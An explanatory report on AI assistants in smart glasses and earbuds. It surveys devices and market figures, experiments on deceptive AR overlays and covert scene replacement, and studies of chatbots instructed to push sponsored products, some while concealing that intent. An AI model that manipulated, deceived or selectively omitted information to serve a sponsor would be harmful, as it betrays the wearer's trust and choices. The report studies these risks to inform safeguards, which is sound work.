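# Safeguards for AI assistants that mediate what users see and hear

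## What does an assistant in glasses or earbuds do to what its wearer sees and hears?

An AI assistant in glasses or earbuds is a program that takes in the wearer's surroundings through cameras and microphones and responds with speech, text or images. The wearer sees or hears this output mixed in with the real scene, and on some devices the output replaces the scene. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and sets its aims. Safeguards are the technical, professional and legal means of keeping such an assistant from working against the wearer.

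A traveller with forty minutes between trains in a foreign station is wearing noise-cancelling earbuds and glasses with a small display. When the traveller looks up at the departure board, the glasses show "platform 7, 14:52" beside it. A loudspeaker announcement comes in a language the traveller does not speak, and the earbuds play a translation a second or two later. The traveller asks where to eat, and the assistant recommends one of the five cafés in the hall. Meanwhile, the earbuds have muted a drill on the next platform and much of the noise of the hall.

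### From the camera to the ear

An assistant in glasses or earbuds works in four steps. Sensors record the wearer's surroundings, a model interprets the recording, the system determines whether to output anything, and a display or earpiece delivers any output.

The sensors differ little from one product to the next. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve representative models. Where makers give camera details, resolution ranges from 8 to 16 megapixels, and every model has between three and six microphones. Nearly all have motion sensors that steady the picture. Three are known to have spatial sensing that locates objects around the wearer, which a device needs to keep a label attached to a particular door or shelf. Public materials do not show whether the other nine have it. In some models, a low-power chip detects a wake word or movement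 while the main processor sleeps. The chips in the frame cannot run the largest AI models, so the glasses send harder reasoning to remote servers. A provider can therefore change how the assistant behaves without changing anything on the glasses.

The middle steps are easiest to follow in Alpha-Service, a research prototype that Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Service*, built on AI glasses. A small vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) runs continuously on the video stream, looking for a spoken command or a sign that the wearer needs something. When it finds either, it activates a larger model that analyses the scene in detail. A language model then splits the task into parts, searches the web if it rates its own knowledge as insufficient, retrieves notes on earlier conversations from a memory file, and merges everything into one answer.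 The last unit shortens that answer to a brief instruction and reads it aloud in a synthetic voice, though in some settings it can output nothing.

Much of the information is lost before it reaches the wearer, some of it by design. The shortening step removes explanation and keeps what the model treats as essential. That suits a mechanic with both hands in a machine, but it gives the wearer a conclusion without the reasons for it. The wearer also doesn't learn when the system found something but didn't report it. An outsider can also change the result by tampering with any of the steps.

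An assistant can answer questions its wearer asks, or it can be proactive and speak or display something unprompted. Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a museum visitor looking at a pot. In the first case, the visitor types a question about the pot. In the second, the system detects what the visitor is looking at, infers that they are curious, searches the web and begins to talk.

Timing is the hard part of proactive operation, because the system has to help soon enough to be useful without offering help so often that it becomes a nuisance. It has to detect that the wearer's situation has changed and work out what the new situation is. For example, a person who stops watching a film may have taken a phone call or may only have left the room for a minute.

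When an assistant acts proactively, it also chooses the subject for the wearer. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, a wearer arrives at Cinque Terre, on the Italian coast. A general-purpose assistant names the place and offers a travel guide. A personalised one uses the wearer's past searches, taste for food documentaries and habit of buying wine to suggest restaurants and tastings. The wearer may well be pleased, but had not asked about restaurants. Much everyday use falls between proactive help and answering requests. For example, someone asks once for walking directions, and the assistant then speaks at every corner.

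### Adding, altering, removing and timing

The assistant can change what its wearer sees and hears in four ways. It can add something that was not there, such as a label or a voice. It can alter how a real thing looks or sounds, for example by showing a sign in another language. It can remove a real object or sound from what the wearer perceives, which researchers call diminished reality. It can also control when something reaches the wearer, which includes holding things back.

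How an assistant can change what its wearer sees and hears depends on the device's optics and acoustics. A see-through display has clear lenses and adds light to a scene that the wearer still sees directly. It cannot remove the light coming from a single object, so it cannot erase a poster. It can only cover the poster with a brighter image, called an overlay, and the poster may still show through. A pass-through display is a closed headset that shows the world as camera video, and software can change any part of that video before the wearer sees it.

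Audio devices differ in a similar way. The small speakers in the arms of most smart glasses are open earpieces, which leave the ear canal free. They can add sound and at most drown out what is already there. Sealed earbuds block the canal and cancel part of what still gets in by playing an inverted copy of it. Their microphones also pick up outside sound, which software can boost, filter or drop before the earbuds play it. The seal is never perfect, and loud noises leak through.

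| Device | Adding | Altering | Removing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through display | Yes | Only by covering the object with an overlay | No; an overlay can obscure | Its own images only |
| Pass-through display | Yes | Yes, any part of the view | Yes | Its own images and the view of the world |
| Open earpiece | Yes | No | No; louder sound can mask | Its own sounds only |
| Sealed earbuds | Yes | Yes, for sound that comes through the microphones | Largely; some sound leaks in | Its own sounds and most outside sound |

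See-through displays and open earpieces are supplementing channels. They add to direct sight or hearing, so the wearer can, at least in principle, check the assistant against the original. Pass-through video and sealed earbuds are replacing channels, which stand in for direct sight or hearing and leave the wearer with only the device's version until they take the device off.

Researchers usually define smart glasses as devices that supplement sight. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists continued access to the physical surroundings as one of the five characteristics of the devices it surveys. Closed headsets do not meet this condition.

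Whether a device works as a replacing channel depends on the wearer as well as the hardware. A traveller who took the earbuds out would hear the original announcement, but couldn't use it without knowing the language. This applies even more strongly to disabled wearers. Scientific American's *AI’s next battleground is your body* describes glasses that read signs and menus aloud to people with impaired vision and caption conversations for people with impaired hearing. For a blind wearer, an open earpiece takes the place of sight, so it works as a replacing channel even though it blocks nothing.

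### Three risks to the wearer

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the wearer or bypassing their judgement. The station assistant would manipulate the traveller if it claimed that only one café was still open, when all five were, because that café's owner pays the provider. Some providers have commercial reasons to steer people. *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, notes that Meta's advertising business pays for heavy subsidies on its glasses. This is evidence that Meta has a motive to steer wearers, but not that it manipulates them.

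Selective omission is leaving out information that would have changed the wearer's belief or choice. For example, a station loudspeaker might announce that the 14:52 will run late and that an earlier train accepts the same tickets, but the assistant translates only the part about the delay. Everything the traveller hears is true, but they wait for the delayed train because they don't know they could take the earlier one.

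An assistant captures attention when it draws the wearer's eyes, ears or thoughts away from something that needs them. A message about a coffee order that lights up as the wearer steps onto an escalator would do this, even if it is accurate and the wearer wanted the coffee.

All three can occur on either kind of channel, but their strength depends on the channel. A false claim about the cafés fails if the traveller looks across the hall and sees the lights on, but pass-through video could show those cafés dark. An assistant on a supplementing channel can leave things out of its own reports, while one on a replacing channel can also remove them from the scene. The difference is less clear for attention, because a bright overlay on a clear lens competes with whatever is behind it.

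Phones carry all three risks too, but a phone spends much of the day in a pocket, and its screen has an edge that shows where the software stops. Glasses point their camera wherever the head turns, and some research models also track the eyes, so the assistant can respond to what the wearer is looking at or talking about. Providers present the lack of a visible edge as a benefit. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) criticizes the habit of looking down at screens and promises technology that "fades into the background". A less noticeable device gives the wearer fewer occasions to compare its version with an unaltered view, which requires taking the glasses off or asking someone else what they see.

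An "always on" assistant may sense continuously, but only until its small battery runs out. Popa (2026), in *Snap launches its AR glasses at $2,195 as a consumer product*, reports a four-hour battery life for Snap's glasses.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Most AI glasses in use have no display, so the assistant can only talk to the wearer. Models without a display made up 96% of AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). Meta shipped 94% of those (Horne, 2026, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*). Shipments of models with an AR display grew by 449% in a year from a very small base. The Chinese maker Rokid accounted for 41% of these shipments and Meta for 37%.

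The market is still modest in absolute numbers. Another research firm, Omdia, counted 8.7 million AI glasses shipped in 2025, about 7.4 million of them from Meta, according to TelecomLead's *AI Glass Market Reaches 8.7 mn in 2025 as Meta Leads Market*. Omdia counted 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026). These figures are for shipments, and the number of pairs people wear every day is unknown.

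About one pair of smart glasses in six has a display by IDC's count, against one in twenty-five by Counterpoint's. A Chinese business newspaper's report, 每日经济新闻's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026), gives IDC's figures for the second quarter of 2026 as 2.494 million audio and camera glasses, 505,000 glasses with displays and 548,000 closed headsets. The most likely reason for the difference is that IDC includes tethered display glasses, which plug into another device and serve mainly as a private screen. MacTech's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports that tethered glasses accounted for almost all the recent growth in display glasses that Omdia measured. Counterpoint's narrower count is probably the better guide to who mediates a wearer's view of the street.

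In China, self-contained AR glasses with displays already outsell glasses without a screen. They made up 34% of the 240,000 consumer AI and AR devices sold there in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 22% for glasses without a screen, according to 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Google and Samsung's smart glasses go on sale on 10 December from $395 (Mehta, 2026, *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*). They work through sound, and versions with displays will come later (Schenck, 2026, *Samsung Android XR smart glasses pre-orders get started on November 12*). They give spoken directions and can operate apps on the wearer's phone. In Google's demonstration, a person walking past a café gave one voice command, the assistant prepared a coffee order on the phone, and the person confirmed it with a single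 tap (Popular Science, 2026, *Google’s Android XR smart glasses hope to succeed*).

At the other end of the price range, Snap has begun shipping its $2,195 SPECS to customers who ordered early, and new orders should follow in early 2027, according to GadgetBond's *Snap begins shipping $2,195 SPECS AR glasses* (2026). SPECS have see-through displays for both eyes and spatial sensing that can hold images in place. Meta's Ray-Ban Display, on sale since September 2025, has a display for one eye, and Yuan and colleagues found no public information on whether it has such sensing.

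Replacing channels for sight are also on sale, but shipments are falling. Second-quarter shipments of mixed-reality headsets, which are closed and show the room as video, fell by 22.3% in a year, and Meta made 89.6% of them, according to IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026). Noise-cancelling earbuds with a mode that lets outside sound through, such as Apple's AirPods Pro, have been ordinary consumer goods for years. Far more people have therefore had their hearing replaced in this way than their sight.

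These products do less to what the wearer sees and hears than their hardware allows. They answer questions, translate, caption, give directions and cancel noise, mostly when the wearer asks or changes a setting. An assistant that watches continuously and chooses when to speak is still largely a research project. Yuan and colleagues list proactive assistance as a problem for future work, as do Gao and colleagues. Erasing or rewriting a chosen object in a live view is also still done mainly in laboratories, on closed headsets, where experimenters have begun to test whether people notice.

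## Can wearers tell when the device has changed what they see?

Wearers of closed headsets often miss such changes, and many of those who notice one act on it anyway. The most detailed evidence comes from *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 people used an Apple Vision Pro, a pass-through headset, for four everyday tasks. Each task came with a helper app that contained a deception. The participants thought they were evaluating the apps. They practised for about ten minutes in an environment without deceptions, spent about 25 minutes on the tasks, and then filled in questionnaires and gave an interview. The researchers revealed the deceptions only after the interview.

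### Four types of deception

Wang and colleagues drew their deceptions from workshops in which 12 researchers in security and headset design devised 36 scenarios. They sorted 29 of these by comparing the objects in the room with the objects the wearer perceives. If π(o) stands for the physical counterpart of a perceived object o, there are two ways to deceive. An injection adds at least one object that has no counterpart, so π(o) is empty. An overlay adds no objects, but makes a real one look like something it is not. Each divides in two:

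- A cloned object is an injected copy of something already in the scene.
- A phantom object is an injected item with no original in the scene.
- A disguised object is a real one that an overlay turns into a different kind of thing, so the type of o differs from the type of π(o).
- An altered object keeps its type, but the overlay changes an attribute such as its brand, colour or condition.

The scheme has no place for removal, where a physical object has no perceived counterpart at all.

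For the cloned objects, participants built a model from blocks while the app placed three virtual copies among the real blocks on the table. Touching a copy started a ten-second video advertisement. All 26 participants touched at least one, though some did so out of curiosity or to check. Twenty-two mistook a copy for a real block at least once, ten of them twice and five all three times.

In a desk-tidying task, virtual flowers disguised the waste bin as a flower pot, virtual pens and scissors disguised a water cup as a pen holder, and virtual fruit disguised a file tray as a fruit basket. Twenty-two people gave up on the chore that needed the bin because they concluded there was no bin. Seventeen gave up on the chore that needed the cup. Only seven gave up on the one that needed the tray, because most participants saw that the fruit was virtual and worked out what was underneath.

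In the shopping task, participants chose between physically identical T-shirts, notebooks and canvas bags. The app overlaid an attractive design on the more expensive item in each pair and an off-putting design on the cheaper one. For example, the more expensive shirt carried a Nike logo and the cheaper one said "Abibas". The researchers coded the overlays as influencing 22 people's decisions about the shirts, 23 about the notebooks and 22 about the bags.

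The phantom objects were a wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes, placed along the route between the other tasks, where a navigation app drew arrows on the floor. Twenty-three of the 26 participants walked around at least one of them, but only three thought the objects were real.

### Acting on things known to be virtual

The other 20 people who made a detour knew the obstacles were virtual. Some worried that a virtual box might be hiding a real one. Others found it easy to step aside, or did so without thinking. In the shopping task, too, many participants recognised the designs as virtual and still based their choices on them. One explained that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost".

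Avoiding a virtual box is a sensible precaution on a headset that can hide real objects, and it takes only an extra step or two. Choosing a more expensive shirt for a logo that will disappear when the headset comes off is harder to defend. In both cases, though, the app changed what people did without changing what they believed about the object.

Recognising virtual content could also lead wearers to overlook real objects. Eleven participants saw that the flowers on the bin were virtual, assumed the whole flower pot was virtual too, and never considered that a real container might be underneath. Outdoors, a wearer who ignores an obviously virtual puddle could miss a real hole beneath it.

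When participants did check, touch worked better than sight, though it can't be used on things out of reach, such as a sign across the street. Participants looked at shadows, colours and edges, but these clues often failed when an overlay fitted closely to a surface. Checking also took deliberate attention, and one participant soon found it tiring to suspect everything.

Wang and colleagues report that no participant first explained the odd events as an attack. They list 16 first explanations for the advertisements. Seven people blamed a software bug, seven thought the advertisements were part of the experiment, one thought they funded a free app, and one thought they were a sponsor's hidden joke. The seven who suspected the experiment were right, and the researchers acknowledge that their cover story encouraged innocent explanations. The result is therefore good evidence that people in a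 laboratory do not first think of an attack, but weaker evidence of how they would react to a strange advertisement at home.

### How much do the four results prove?

The study had no condition without deceptions. Wang and colleagues argue that it didn't need one because the results would be obvious: nobody gives up on a bin in plain sight, people split about evenly between identical products, and nobody makes a detour on a clear path. The first assumption is reasonable, but the other two are questionable.

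The figures of 22 and 23 out of 26 cannot be compared directly with an even split between the two items, because they also count people whose stated reasons referred to the overlay, whichever item they chose. For the shirts, 19 of the 22 influenced participants favoured the Nike version, and that figure can be compared with an even split. If all 26 participants had chosen at random, 19 or more would have picked that shirt only about once in 70 repeats of the study. The logo, which had the strongest effect of the three designs, therefore probably did shift choices, but by less than the headline figure suggests. The true effect could be somewhat larger than this comparison implies, because fewer than half of shoppers would normally pick the more expensive of two identical shirts, although price may have mattered less here because participants were not spending their own money.

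The right comparison for the obstacles is how many people walk around a virtual object when nobody is trying to fool them, rather than a clear path. Choi, Ohzawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Walking Through or Detour?*, in which 28 people from a university wore a pass-through headset and walked along a path 1.6 metres wide. A plain grey virtual box with a coffee advertisement on it stood in the way. Participants walked through the box in only 29.6% of trials. Fifteen almost never did, while six did so more than 80% of the time. Several who avoided it said they knew they could have walked through, and many said they avoided it out of habit. People walked through wide boxes more often than narrow ones, which is consistent with the idea that they step aside when it takes little effort.

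Most of the detours in the Vision Pro study therefore probably had little to do with how realistic the obstacles were. This makes the study weaker evidence of deception, but the behaviour could still be harmful, because an app could move people off their path with boxes that look like they came from a video game.

Wang and colleagues' data only weakly support their further conclusion that the most effective deceptions were the hardest to detect. Participants rated the shopping and navigation scenes as more plausible than the other two (about 5.5 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), but nearly everyone recognised the obstacles as virtual. The success rates are also too close to rank: 22 people mistook a cloned block, 22 gave up on the bin and 23 avoided an obstacle. The ratings do show that the more plausible deceptions felt smooth to use, so wearers could not have relied on discomfort as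 a warning.

The participants were mostly young, all came from a university mailing list, and 19 of the 26 had used such headsets five times or fewer. Experienced wearers might notice more changes, or fewer if they have stopped looking for them. (The reported ages contain an error, since a range of 20 to 38 with a mean of 26.33 cannot have a standard deviation of 1.53 in a group this size.) The researchers had also modelled the cloned blocks in advance and aligned them by hand, so the test does not show that an app could copy whatever is on a stranger's table.

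Wang and colleagues propose, among other countermeasures, that the headset's platform tag each object as real or virtual. A tag might have helped the people who mistook a virtual block for a real one, but it would have given no new information to the 20 who walked around the obstacles knowing they were virtual.

### Misleading content beside the real thing

An earlier experiment did include a comparison round. In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested 21 people aged 20 to 28, who saw the room as video through a headset with a stereo camera attached. For the first two tasks, participants practised without the headset, then repeated the task wearing it, first with no virtual content and then with interference.

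In one task, participants watched a red box on a real computer screen and clicked as soon as it turned green. When the headset showed a virtual green box while the real one was still red, 15 of the 21 clicked too early, though nobody had done so in the comparison round. When a virtual red box appeared just as the real one turned green, 16 people reacted more than two standard deviations slower than the group's earlier average. The virtual boxes were slightly out of position and partly transparent, so the correct answer was visible the whole time.

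Some of the harm came from virtual content that wasn't false. A virtual green box shown together with the real green one slowed 14 people down, and a virtual red box shown over a real red one led six to click by mistake. The effects also lasted. In the same round, 33 of 84 clicks were slow even when no virtual box appeared, compared with 10 of 168 in the comparison round. Cheng and colleagues did not vary the order of the interference or test helpful virtual content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of misleading overlays from that of unexpected ones.

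Another task tested whether people would miss something real. Participants counted virtual playing cards while an instruction to raise a hand appeared on the real screen. The instruction grew larger and then flashed. Two of the 21 participants responded at once, while 13 responded only after the cards had gone.

Of the 20 participants interviewed, 14 had at first attributed the interference in the clicking and memory tasks to glitches. Some thought it was meant to help them. Ten guessed that it was a deliberate part of the study, and two worked out its full purpose, but these participants' performance suffered too. As in the Vision Pro study, people became suspicious fairly easily once they remembered they were in an experiment, but their suspicion gave them little protection.

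### Replacing the whole view

These experiments all changed a few objects in an otherwise real scene. *SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) replaced the whole scene. The system first builds a three-dimensional model of the room. While the wearer is watching live video through a pass-through headset, it switches to the model, manipulates the view, and later switches back. One manipulation is redirected walking. When the wearer's head turns, the displayed scene turns by a slightly different amount, so the wearer changes course without realising it. Virtual reality designers use this technique to fit large virtual spaces into small rooms.

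The switch relies on change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene, and inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible while attending to something else. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation. The researchers then revealed that a manipulation had taken place and ran the test again, but participants still could not detect the switch.

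This is the strongest evidence that a replacing channel can fool even a wearer who has been warned. The method needs a good model of the place, so it is more practical in a living room than on a busy street, where people and cars move. The evidence also covers only whether wearers can tell that the view is live. A person who cannot tell the model from the video might still notice if the model were missing a door.

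### What changes with clear lenses

Light see-through glasses rule out some of these changes because they can cover real things but cannot replace the view. Real things also look normal through them. On the Vision Pro, ten of the 26 participants mentioned the quality of the camera video, which made both real and virtual items look somewhat unreal.

*Towards Security and Privacy for Multi-User Augmented Reality* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2018) studied people using augmented reality (AR), which adds computer-made images or sounds to what a person sees or hears of the real world. The 22 participants, in 11 pairs who knew each other, wore Microsoft's HoloLens, a see-through headset much bulkier than glasses. Its images fill an area only about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high. The participants played a shooting game, placed virtual animals around a conference room and built towers from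 virtual blocks, and the researchers interviewed them about the experience.

Eight of the 11 pairs complained about the narrow field of view, but in nine pairs someone described the virtual objects as real or treated them as real. One person feared tripping on the virtual blocks. Five pairs remarked, sometimes with surprise, that the images were solid enough to hide real things, and one man hid from his partner behind a pile of virtual blocks. Another participant worried about mistaking a real open manhole for a virtual one, the same mistake people later made with the bin.

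Lebeck and colleagues recorded which themes came up in each pair and did not try to fool anyone, so their study doesn't measure how often people mistake virtual objects for real ones through clear lenses. It does suggest that people's habit of treating virtual objects as solid persists even with a narrow, imperfect display.

The glasses on sale in 2026 vary in how much of this they could reproduce. Snap's SPECS could show a virtual sign on a real door, but text floating in the corner of the view on a small one-eye display is unlikely to pass for a wet-floor sign. Such text could still influence wearers who know it is virtual. Participants in the shopping task chose based on designs that they knew were virtual, and those in the clicking task reacted to translucent boxes even with the real one in plain view. These results are more likely to apply to light glasses than the finding that people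 mistook virtual blocks for real ones. A false price or warning beside a product could affect what wearers buy even if none of them took it for part of the product.

### Altered and synthetic sound

Glasses without a display can mislead their wearers only through sound. There is less evidence here, and Wang and colleagues tested only vision.

Cheng and colleagues also tested sound by having participants memorise sequences of flashing buttons while the headset played ringtones or notification sounds. Seven of the 20 people interviewed at first thought the sounds were real, and one wondered who was calling. The sounds had little effect on performance at an easy level, but at a harder one 12 of the 21 participants failed, compared with two in the comparison round.

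Those were simple recordings, but more advanced systems simulate how sound from a particular spot would reach each ear, and update it as the listener moves. *Auditory and Visual Virtualization in 6DoF XR* (2026) tested such a system, and most participants reported difficulty telling simulated sources from real ones. The system ran in real time and treated the room as a simple box. It also used a generic model of the listener's ears, so good results did not require measuring each wearer. When participants could see real loudspeakers, they leaned slightly towards judging the sounds real. They were also better at detecting differences than in a fully virtual room, perhaps because they could compare what they heard with what they saw.

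People can find the task difficult and still succeed at it. The researchers compare their result with earlier work in which listeners had little confidence in their answers even when they could reliably pick out the virtual sources. A wearer in that position has the information needed to detect a fake but may not trust it enough to act.

Sight can also make up for flaws in the sound. *Impact of HRTF individualisation and head movements in a real/virtual localisation task* (2025) summarises earlier research on this effect. (An HRTF, or head-related transfer function, describes how a person's head and ears shape incoming sound.) Even when the simulation places a sound inaccurately, a listener may hear it as coming from a real object they can see. At the station, a synthetic announcement could seem to come from the loudspeaker on the wall even if the earbuds placed it slightly to one side.

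These experiments all add sounds, so they do not test whether people notice when earbuds change a word in a real announcement or leave out a sentence. Those possibilities are more worrying for someone wearing sealed earbuds. Sounds are also harder to check than objects. Someone who doubts that a block is real can reach out and touch it, but by the time a traveller takes out an earbud to check an announcement, it may be over.

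## How far can an assistant steer what its wearer chooses?

An assistant can steer its wearer by recommending, warning and reminding, without altering anything in the scene. In one online shopping experiment, a chatbot instructed to promote certain books changed the choices of about one in three shoppers. It ran on an ordinary screen and had access only to what the shoppers typed. Glasses and earbuds could also track where wearers look and how their bodies react, but there is much less evidence that this would make an assistant more persuasive.

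Designers have used computers to influence people for decades. B. J. Fogg, a behavioural scientist at Stanford, called such products persuasive technology and their study captology, a term that Sasaki (2025) applies to AI in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. In Fogg's account, people act when motivation, ability and a prompt are present at the same time. Advice to take the stairs therefore fails if it reaches someone already in the lift. A phone can time its prompts by the clock or by location, whereas smart glasses can detect a hand reaching for the lift button. Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems* that the right moment for a prompt depends on the situation.

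### The feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares a manipulative assistant with a thermostat. A homeowner sets a target temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off to keep the room close to the target. In Rosenberg's version, the wearer takes the place of the house. The target is an "influence objective", such as getting the wearer to enter a particular shop and buy a particular product. Cameras, microphones, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors do the work of the thermometer, and a generative AI system controls what the wearer sees and hears. The system runs through a cycle:

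1. It tries to influence the wearer, for example with a remark about a car.
2. It detects the reaction in the wearer's gaze, voice, face, pupils or pulse.
3. It adjusts its tactics to suit that reaction.
4. It repeats these steps to get as close as it can to the objective.

Rosenberg's main example is a wearer in a coffeehouse who is thinking of buying a car. While the wearer looks away, the glasses add a photorealistic couple at the next table, whom the wearer takes for ordinary customers. The couple chat about the car they have just bought. The wearer's attention fades when they discuss the sound system and sharpens when they mention the engine, so the system shifts the conversation to performance.

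Sasaki's experiment gives the scene some support. In a three-way text conversation, people changed their attitudes more when another AI agent accepted the persuader's arguments, and less when it resisted them. However, the participants took part in the conversation rather than just overhearing it.

It would be hard to show such a convincing couple on the light glasses on sale in 2026, but the loop can work with a voice alone. In an essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg extends the argument to earbuds and pendants, arguing that people who get useful advice from a voice all day will tend to trust it and may not notice when its purpose changes from helping them to selling to them.

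The loop is less dependable than the comparison with a thermostat suggests. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, and a working heater always warms the room. Glasses would measure pupil size and gaze, which respond to a change in the light or a passing dog as well as to talk of engines, and no remark reliably raises a person's intention to buy. An assistant that misread its wearer could talk them out of buying the car. Rosenberg's argument therefore depends on how far an assistant pursuing a sponsor's aim can shift people's choices, and on how much further it can shift them by monitoring their reactions. Experiments have tested both, but they have tested the first much better than the second.

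### Selling books by conversation

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so shoppers who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

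About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of the results. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time and showed its suggestions in a row that participants could swipe through. For one of these groups, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups was also warned that the chatbot would promote some products, which were labeled "Sponsored." For another, the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent.

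| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across participants.

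Ranking alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The neutral chatbot's 26.8% was above chance but not significantly different from the search page's result. Active persuasion added another 34.4 percentage points, which is the source of the "one shopper in three" figure. The five models did not differ significantly, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

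With the warning and the label, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book. The fall of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but labels may still reduce sponsored choices, since the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Salvi and colleagues also ran the unlabelled condition in January and the labelled one in February, so the comparison is between two separately recruited groups. Even a 12-point fall would leave the rate near 49%, far above the rate with the neutral chatbot.

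The researchers suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot argued. The chatbot behaved almost the same with the label, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Concealing the persuasion made the chatbot less persuasive but its bias harder to detect. Only 14.6% of people reported any bias when the persuasion was concealed, compared with 22.3% when it was open. People who noticed the open persuasion could usually say which books the chatbot had favoured, so the low detection scores mostly reflect people who never suspected anything.

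After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced participants, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money more often. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

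The stakes were low, however. Most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot study almost everyone took the cash when offered two dollars. Someone who barely cares which novel they get is easier to steer than someone choosing a car or a doctor. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match its products to likely buyers, whereas the sponsored books in this experiment were picked at random.

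The transcripts also show how the chatbots steered shoppers. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, wrote on average 67 more words about each of them, and tied them to the shopper's stated tastes. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. They rarely made things up. The tactics most strongly associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book were hedging about the alternatives and underselling them, followed by tailoring the pitch to the shopper. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in response to each conversation.

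An earpiece could strengthen or weaken the effect. An assistant can comfortably suggest only one or two books aloud, so a wearer might never hear about the fourth or fifth, and being first could matter more than it did on the screen. But a wearer standing in a bookshop can see the shelf and pick up a book the assistant did not mention.

### Does it help to read the wearer's reactions?

The book chatbots already ran a simple version of Rosenberg's loop, since they made a pitch, read the typed answer and replied to it. Salvi and colleagues had no condition in which people read a fixed persuasive text, so their experiment does not show how much adjusting to people's answers contributed.

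In *Sensed but Not Told*, a small study by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the software sent the chatbot measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

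While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the signals. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Once participants knew about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the researchers found no clear change in the effect on opinions. Everyone learned about the sensing halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain this drop.

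This study is the nearest thing to a direct test of Rosenberg's claim, and it points in Rosenberg's favour, but it does not show that the chatbot read anyone correctly. In the sensing conversations, the chatbot received both the signals and an instruction to adapt, so either could explain the result. It also asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions in those conversations, which may be what persuaded people. A condition that fed the chatbot another person's heartbeat would separate these explanations. The study also measured only people's opinions a few minutes after a conversation, not what they did.

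Much larger experiments suggest that tailoring a conversation to the individual adds little to its persuasive effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations about political issues with 76,977 British adults. It tested three ways of using personal information: putting the person's starting opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with personal details such as age and party, and using the same details to select the most promising replies. A typical conversation moved opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, though some of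 the most persuasive models also became less accurate under that instruction.

Two other results from these experiments are more relevant to the loop. In the first, people either had a conversation with a model or read a 200-word message from the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, so the fixed message achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. Responding to the person contributed at most roughly the remaining third, since some of that difference may have arisen because the conversations took longer and had room for more facts.

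In the second, the researchers trained a separate model to predict, from the conversation so far, which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. This closely resembles the third step of Rosenberg's cycle, except that it relies on words rather than pupils. The method added 2.32 points for open-source models but only 0.63 for commercial ones. The researchers think a version that can switch between styles of argument could do better.

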